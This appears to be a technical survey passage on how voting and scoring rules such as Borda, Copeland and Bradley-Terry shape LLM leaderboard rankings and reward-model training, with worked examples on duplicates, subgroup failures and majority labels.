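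A stricter test required the lower-ranked model to move so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of removals rose from two to 19. A few votes can swap two nearly tied models, but it takes many more to make the reversed order look well supported. The intervals don't account for judge bias or for dependence between votes on the same prompt, so they may be too narrow.

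Thirty random changes barely affected the overall Chatbot Arena order, but thirty carefully chosen reversals lowered its Kendall's tau with the original order to about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places.

Removing an entire model had a larger effect on Chatbot Arena. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model, which had taken part in 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The same test on MT-bench removed 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the other models.

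## Extra models, duplicates and judges who disagree

A variant's score depends on which other variants, questions and judges are included in the comparison. Adding a slightly worse copy of one variant can change the winner. A pooled score can also rank a variant first even though it comes last on a whole type of question.

### Adding one copy

Without C, two lists in the duplicate example rank A above B and three rank B above A, so B wins under all four rules. Adding C directly below A in every list doesn't change the judge's opinion of A and B, but A now wins under Borda, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, while B still wins under Copeland.

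Under Borda, adding C gives A five more wins and B only three, which turns A's 2–3 deficit into a 7–6 lead. Bradley-Terry also puts A ahead because its order depends on the same totals. Plackett-Luce does too, because B finishes last when it loses to A, whereas A still finishes second when it loses to B. Copeland gives A and B one point each for beating C, so B keeps its lead.

Adding a copy of A that always ranks directly below it raises A's Borda lead over a rival B by the number of lists in which A beats B. With k such copies, A finishes ahead of B if it beats B in more than 1/(k + 2) of the lists. Nine copies are enough to put A ahead of a rival that beats it in 90% of the lists.

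This works only because C is consistently worse than A. If the two were equally good and each ranked above the other half the time, A would stay behind B. Adding an equal copy of A gives A an average of half a point per list and gives each rival an average equal to its win rate against A, so A gains on rivals it usually beats and loses ground to those that usually beat it.

In the five-variant study by Sana and colleagues, Hard Panel's Borda lead over US-Rep also depends on which other variants were included. The lead is 0.341, but only 0.152 of that comes from the direct comparison between the two, where Hard Panel ranked higher in 57.6% of lists. The rest comes from how they did against the other three variants.

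### Several checkpoints of one method

A training run usually produces several checkpoints, saved versions of the model. If a team enters them all and the judge consistently ranks the weaker ones just below the best, the best checkpoint's Borda and Bradley-Terry scores rise relative to those of rival models.

Extra entries can help a developer even when no checkpoint is better than another. Hays and colleagues assume that voters follow Bradley-Terry exactly and prove that a developer with a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first can still gain by submitting copies. Each copy collects its own random votes, and the developer benefits from the luckiest. If two teams have equally good models and one enters a second copy, that team's chance of coming first rises from one half to two thirds, assuming every order of the three entries is equally likely. This applies to any rule that treats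 all variants alike, including Copeland.

Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. If a developer ranks copy 1 above copy 2, the developer's best score is therefore always copy 1's, and a lucky result for copy 2 can't raise it. A team comparing its own methods can get the same protection by using separate questions to choose one checkpoint per method before the main comparison.

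### What Copeland guarantees

If there is a Condorcet winner, copies of a losing variant cannot displace it under Copeland, as long as each copy sits next to its original in every list. The winner then beats each copy by the same margin as it beats the original. If the winner is copied, a copy may take first place, but an unrelated variant cannot.

This protection disappears when there is no Condorcet winner. For example, in the earlier cycle of eleven lists over P, Q and R, all three tie under Copeland, and Borda breaks the tie in favour of P. We can then add R2, a copy of R ranked directly below it in every list.

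| Variant | Copeland before | Borda total before | Copeland after | Borda total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 13 | 1 | 18 |
| Q | 1 | 11 | 2 | 19 |
| R | 1 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| R2 | – | – | 1 | 9 |

Adding one inferior copy changes the winner. P drops out of the tie, and R now wins the tie-break on Borda points, although it previously had the fewest.

### Reward learning that resists duplicates

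Duplicates also affect reward training, because a language model often produces many versions of the same answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that when an answer very similar to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same reward and the other rewards barely change. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this requirement, even when the data contain the true win rates.

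Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the possible answers fill a unit square and the data contain three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer close to one of the 0.375 corners gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, only a little more than the corner had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this version meets their requirement if people's rewards for similar answers are also similar.

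They tested both fits on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, adding near-duplicates moved the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They built the data to show the problem, so the test doesn't measure how often duplicates distort real reward models.

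The method needs a measure of distance between answers and a definition of the space of possible answers. As Halpern and colleagues point out, developers no longer have to find the duplicates but must still decide which answers count as close. The proof also assumes enough comparisons of every pair, but a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison.

The weights don't fully solve the duplicate example either. If A and C share one variant's weight equally, A still leads B by 57.5% to 55% on weighted average win rate, counting each variant's match with itself as half a win. The theory covers copies that judges find about as good as the original, but C loses to A every time. For a handful of variants, entering only one from each training recipe is simpler.

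### A variant that fails on some questions

Suppose a judge ranks models U, V and W on 100 questions. The judge ranks them U, V, W on all 70 everyday questions and V, W, U on all 30 questions about medicines.

| Score | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda average | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Copeland | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry strength | 0.66 | 0.50 | −1.16 |
| Plackett-Luce weight | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
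| Borda average, everyday questions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda average, medicine questions | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All four rules put U first, and none of the pooled scores shows that U came last on every medicine question. Scoring the two question types separately reveals it. A team could then release V, improve U on medicines, or send medicine questions to V and the rest to U.

The pooled winner also depends on the mix of questions. V overtakes U when everyday questions make up less than about 69% of the total under Plackett-Luce, 67% under Borda and Bradley-Terry, and 50% under Copeland. A pooled Borda average is the average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the lists, so a reader who expects half the questions to be about medicines can recalculate it as 1.0 for U and 1.5 for V. Pooled Copeland scores can't be recalculated from the group scores, because those leave out the margin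 of each pairwise win.

Splitting the lists by judge can be just as informative. If the split example comes from two groups of judges, X beats Z in every list from one group and in none from the other, although the pooled figure is 55%. Checking for this requires a record of who produced each list, since it may not be possible to identify the groups from anonymous pairs.

### Arena votes by language

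Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to groups of Arena votes, using about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. In the rankings for language families, the top five models overall were an average of 5 to 14 places away from their overall ranks. Grok-4 ranked last for Afro-Asiatic languages.

Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that most decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same two models (nearly two-thirds in the abstract, 72% in the introduction). But votes also cancel when everyone has the same tastes and the models are close. If every voter prefers one model 60% of the time, 80% of the votes cancel.

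Moondra and colleagues also find that five rankings "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote is covered if at least one ranking predicts its winner with enough confidence. High coverage is easy to achieve with several rankings, because a ranking with very wide gaps between scores and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote.

Rankings fitted to each language's votes also predicted those votes better than the overall ranking did. However, some language groups may have had as few as 50 votes, which is too few to estimate 52 strengths, and a ranking fitted to so few votes will match them closely whatever the voters prefer. Random groups of votes produced smaller gaps between models than language groups did, which suggests that language matters, but the comparison is only fair if the random groups were equally small.

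### Leaderboards that represent groups

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes a ranking that represents large groups of users without first identifying them. The ranking must satisfy local stability, which means that for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it.

The paper gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, users have ten different rankings, but every pair of models has the same 60–40 result. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models alphabetically in both. Every user's favourite in the second population is among the top three, but in the first, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third.

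The team simulated users from Arena votes to test the condition on realistic data. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of the top 20 models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and gave each simulated user a noisy copy of one category's ranking. When the noise was low, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking broke the condition for both the top four and the top five models. At a medium level it broke the condition only for the top five, and at a high level it never did. Two algorithms that the team designed met the condition in every case.

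Two categories, with published weights of 17% and 13% of users, put an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but it ranked sixth overall. Before noise, about 30% of users therefore preferred it to the whole top five, which exceeds the local stability limits of 25% for four models and 20% for five. The practical harm looks small, though, because the second choices in those two categories were Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and ChatGPT-4o, the top two models overall. Local stability counts how many people would prefer an excluded model, but not how much better they think it is.

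The new algorithms also need more comparisons from each user than Arena collects. In one run, a single simulated user answered up to 95 comparisons, which the algorithm chose during the run. The proven guarantee is also loose, since it limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/k for a set of k models and is therefore informative only when k exceeds 16.

A team with complete ranked lists can check the condition by counting lists. In the split example, the top two are X and Y, and 45% of lists put Z above both, just within the 50% limit. For k = 1 the limit is 100%, so the condition doesn't help a team choose a single model.

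### Lotteries over models

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank, so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets 100%. In the cycle of P, Q and R, the probabilities are 5/11, 1/11 and 5/11. Adding R2 doesn't change them, because R2 gets zero.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this protection holds for any added copy that does no better than its original against any opponent. Halpern and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover all near-copies, since a tiny difference can sometimes change the lottery.

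A maximal lottery can neglect some groups because it pools margins across all of them. In the medicine example, U is the Condorcet winner, so it gets 100% of the probability despite coming last on every medicine question. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which uses a separate table of margins for each group. It maximizes the worst result over a range of possible group sizes, and the analyst chooses how far those sizes may differ from the ones in the data.

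If medicine questions could make up any share from 10% to 50%, the robust lottery would still choose U every time, because U would never lose a majority. If they could make up any share at all, it would choose U and V equally often. Its worst-case win rate, against the best opponent on one type of question, would then be 25%, compared with zero for either model alone. But if the team can recognise medicine questions, sending them all to V is better than drawing a model at random.

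On Arena votes in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, the pooled lottery selected Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. An earlier version of the paper, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, gives the robust lottery's probabilities as 36.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% for DeepSeek R1, 27.4% for an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% for Claude Opus 4. On votes left out of the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-off groups and modestly lowered it in the best-off ones. A robust lottery is most useful as a shortlist of complementary models.

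### The case for one score

Many teams can release only one model, so someone has to decide how much each group counts. A team that uses a pooled score can make that decision explicit by choosing the weights deliberately and publishing them. Hays and colleagues note that buyers, investors and researchers also use rankings to choose between models, which is harder with a separate ranking for each group.

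Scores for separate groups are also noisier. Suppose Sana and colleagues divided their 3,000 questions into five equal groups, and Soft Panel's true win rate over Full PRISM was 52% in each. Full PRISM would still have a roughly even chance of coming out ahead in at least one group. If they scored each of the 75 rules separately, with 40 questions per rule, the 95% interval for Hard Panel against Full PRISM would extend about 14 points either side of the estimate.

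In the pair of models with the most extreme language difference that Khalaf and colleagues highlight, English voters preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini. The three smaller groups contributed only 5, 17 and 10 comparisons. With five votes between equally good models, one of them wins by at least 4–1 about 38% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues also picked out the pairs with the most disagreement, which makes chance results more likely to be included.

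A team can limit these false alarms by choosing a few large groups before it sees the results, and by collecting extra questions wherever a failure would be serious. It can still rank the variants by a single score after excluding any that fall below a minimum standard in one of those groups. In the medicine example, excluding any variant that usually comes last on medicine questions would remove U, and V would win under all four scoring rules.

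## The same rules inside reward training

The loss used to train a reward model acts as a voting rule among the annotators who compare the answers. The standard loss follows the Borda count, and a loss based on majority labels follows the Copeland score. In evaluation, a scoring rule may therefore favour variants trained with the same rule.

### Hidden context

A reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, but an annotator's choice also depends on what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following and random lapses of judgement. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the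 grant less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

The Bradley-Terry loss pools comparisons across these hidden differences. If the model can give each answer any reward, the data are unlimited and every pair is equally likely to appear, the rewards put the answers in Borda order, for the reason given in the Bradley-Terry section. The following case comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, with the answers renamed K, L and M. Each number is the value a group places on an answer.

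| Annotators | K | L | M | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | K, L, M |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | L, M, K |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | M, L, K |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | K, L, M |

K beats both L and M 60–40, and L beats M 90–10. The average win rates are 60% for K, 65% for L and 25% for M, so L gets the highest reward. But K has the highest average value, and most annotators rank it first.

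Copeland would still pick K if the first group valued it at 4 instead of 10, because every ranking would stay the same. But K's average value would fall to 2.4 and L would be the best answer, so Copeland's choice of K doesn't make it the better rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. They also show that the standard loss does recover it if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. K breaks this condition because opinions on it vary far more than on L or M.

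The Borda order also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the duplicate example, A wins with 7 points to B's 6. A would drop to 5 points and B would win if two of the three annotators who prefer B reported B, C, A instead of B, A, C.

Hidden context can also come from mixing two sets of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a data set in which some labels mark the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which instruction applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half under the other instruction. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

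| Training labels | Harmful answer gets the higher reward | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of rewards for each answer and scores the answer near the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so its score falls. The experiment shows that mixing instructions can cause failures, but the relabelling made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data.

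Halpern and colleagues note that what the trained model writes depends on how likely each answer was before training, as well as on the order of the rewards. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(reward gap ÷ β), where β is the penalty's weight. In the duplicate example, A's fitted strength is about 0.31 above B's. If the starting model writes B three times as often as A, the trained model still writes B about twice as often when β is 1, but writes A about seven times as often as B when β is 0.1.

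### Training on majority labels

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small change for data in which several annotators label each pair. Developers replace the separate labels with one label for the majority's choice, then train as usual. Each pair now counts once, so an answer's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats by majority. Bradley-Terry ranks answers by total wins, so its order becomes the Copeland order.

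In the duplicate example, the fifteen raw comparisons become three majority labels: B over A, B over C and A over C. B now ranks first. A Condorcet winner has no losses under majority labels, so its reward can grow without limit unless there is a penalty. The resulting large reward gaps can push the language model harder towards the majority's choice.

Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary training also finds a Condorcet winner if one answer to a prompt beats all the others and exactly one annotator labels each pair of answers. Each win rate is then 0 or 1, so Borda and Copeland agree. Xiao and colleagues argue that this explains why RLHF works well in practice, since developers rarely pay for a second label on the same pair.

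The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem's winner is the winner among the collected labels, which may not be the majority's choice. Suppose 40% of a large population ranks the answers A, C, B and 60% ranks them B, A, C, and a different random person labels each pair. B, the majority's choice, wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. If one person labels all the pairs, the winner is that person's favourite. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If similar answers recur across prompts, the single labels average out to the population's win rates, which restores the Borda order, with A first.

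The number of annotators per pair matters for the same reason. In this population, a majority of three random annotators prefers B to A 65% of the time. Averaged over many such panels, A wins 1.35 of its two comparisons and B wins 1.30, so A still ranks first. With five annotators per pair, the averages are 1.32 for A and 1.37 for B, so B ranks first. Majority labels from small panels therefore produce scores between Borda and Copeland.

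Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more annotators and more data, and that on current public data sets it is the same as standard RLHF. Two annotators per pair are not enough, because when they disagree there is no majority. In the preference data that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half the "majority" labels would depend on a tie-breaking convention.

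Developers can also postpone the choice of rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda and Copeland can both be computed from a model trained to predict what share of annotators prefers one answer to another. Developers could then switch rules without collecting new labels or retraining that model. Among rules that give fixed points for each place, however, only Borda could be applied this way, because the others need whole rankings.

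A different objection applies to any rule that picks one winner. If three of five annotators prefer one answer, a model that always gives that answer doesn't reflect the other two annotators' preferences. Xiao and colleagues suggest training towards a mixture of answers instead, and approximating each answer's target probability by the share of annotators who rank it first. In the duplicate example, the model would give B 60% of the time and A 40%.

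### When rewards depend on a fixed set of features

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any reward. Real reward models must score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate the reward from features of the text. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Changing one answer's reward then changes the rewards of other answers.

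If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always gets more points under unrestricted Borda. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, training with the Bradley-Terry loss can still give that answer the lower reward. The same is true of a wide class of convex losses, even with complete rankings from every annotator.

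The proof uses six answers and two groups of annotators. Three of the answers have very different features, and each has a near copy. The groups disagree about every pair except one, where both prefer a near copy to its original. The features differ much more in the disputed pairs, so those pairs largely determine the weights. The resulting weights rank that near copy below its original.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example with one annotator and a limit on the size of the weights. In a version with specific numbers, the annotator values the second of two features twice as much as the first. Answer D has features (1, 0), E has (0, 0) and F has (−0.1, 0.1), so the annotator ranks them D, F, E. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at weights of about 0.998 and 0.055.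 These give F a reward of −0.09 and E a reward of 0, which reverses the annotator's preference between them. The total loss is 1.34, while any weights that order all three answers correctly have a loss of at least 1.49. A high weight on the first feature lowers the loss because D differs so much from the other two, and misordering E and F adds little loss because they are so similar. With several annotators, disagreement can have the same effect as the limit, because large weights increase the loss when annotators disagree about the comparisons.

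Majority labels solve only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if the majorities form a consistent order that some set of weights can produce, training on majority labels finds that order. But any rule that uses only majorities can override a unanimous preference. Sometimes no weights can reproduce all the majorities, so the rule has to override at least one, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% majority.

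One proposed rule treats unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. It considers the answers that some permitted set of weights can put first, gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score, and then fills the remaining places in the same way. The rule finds the majority order whenever the weights allow it. An answer that most annotators rank first always wins, and moving the winning answer up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

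To use this rule, developers must replace ordinary loss-based training with a series of small optimisation problems, whose number grows with the square of the number of answers. The rule needs only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, which developers could estimate from samples. But one careless label among thousands is enough to break unanimity and remove the protection. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule outperforms existing methods.

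### Changing the model or the data

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers can protect unanimous preferences while keeping ordinary loss-based training. They treat the principles in a constitution, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity is more common among three principles than among thousands of people, and a reward model is hard to defend if it scores an answer higher than one that is better on all three.

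A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can fail, as can neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. Their polynomial example needs 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. In each case they choose the answers after fixing the model's size, so the proof doesn't show how often a large reward model would fail on ordinary data.

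Changing the data can work, at least for weighted sums. Each comparison can be described by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between answers outside the data. This is because, for weights of a given size, each principle's loss falls as the weights turn towards that principle. If the weights contradicted a unanimous preference, turning them towards it would reduce every principle's loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

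Developers can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling the feature differences before calculating the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Language models represent text with thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. They also show that unequal lengths can cause a failure even when the comparisons cover all directions evenly.

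Even with ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict the majority order. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy's reweighting with restoring both unanimity and majority consistency, but the November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper proves only unanimity and gives a counterexample to majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether following the majority is desirable here. With two principles, the weights would have to jump from one to the other when the first principle's share of the vote passed 50%, and a compromise might be better.

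Dong and colleagues examine a different drawback of richer features. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into a part caused by features too coarse to tell different answers apart and a part caused by preferences that no single set of rewards can fit, such as cycles. Adding features reduces the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real data sets, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the model uses its features, extra features could not raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model would not have to use them. The best number was therefore probably intermediate because of limited data or limits on the fitted rewards.

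### When the evaluation uses the same rule as the training

Suppose five annotators rank A, B and C from the duplicate example as answers to one prompt. A team trains one variant on the raw comparisons and another on the majority labels. If training is strong enough for each variant to give its highest-reward answer, the first gives A and the second gives B. A third variant gives C. A judge with the same preferences as the annotators then ranks the three variants' answers five times.

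| | Trained on raw comparisons | Trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A | B |
| Average Borda score | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Copeland score | 1 | 2 |

Borda ranks the variant trained on raw comparisons first, and Copeland ranks the one trained on majority labels first. Each rule favors the variant whose training followed that rule, so a team's conclusion about whether majority labels improve training would depend on which rule it used.

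This is inferred from the theorems, not from experiments, and it depends on which other variants are in the comparison. Without the third variant, B beats A 3–2 and both rules rank the variant trained on majority labels first. So Borda ranks the other variant higher only if the comparison includes rivals that resemble the answers in the training data. The judge's preferences must also be similar to the annotators'.

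No published experiment seems to have tested the inference directly. The closest is *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which trains Bradley-Terry reward models on both standard and majority labels, using Llama models of three sizes and four data sets with several annotations per pair. But both kinds of reward model are baselines for a new method of modelling uncertainty, and comparing reward models doesn't show how language models trained with them would rank under Borda and Copeland.

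A direct test would need at least three answers per prompt. With only two, raw and majority labels favour the same answer, and the training rules can differ only in the size of the reward gap and in what the model generalises to other prompts. The test would also need several annotators per pair, and *Whose Gold?* notes that few preference data sets record each annotator's labels. It would also need enough variants for a change in ranking to show up. In that paper, two groups of annotators often disagreed about individual items but produced the same ranking of six models. The same amount of disagreement would have changed a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

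The five-variant study by Sana and colleagues largely avoids this problem. All four trained variants used DPO on individual raters' comparisons rather than majority labels, so a match between training and evaluation rules is unlikely to explain the differences among them. The problem arises when a team is testing the training rule itself.

An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that choosing a loss function and choosing an evaluation method are both decisions about how to combine people's preferences. A team that compares training rules should therefore choose its evaluation rule before seeing the results and explain why it suits the model's intended use. It should also report the direct comparison between the two variants, because no third variant can change that result.
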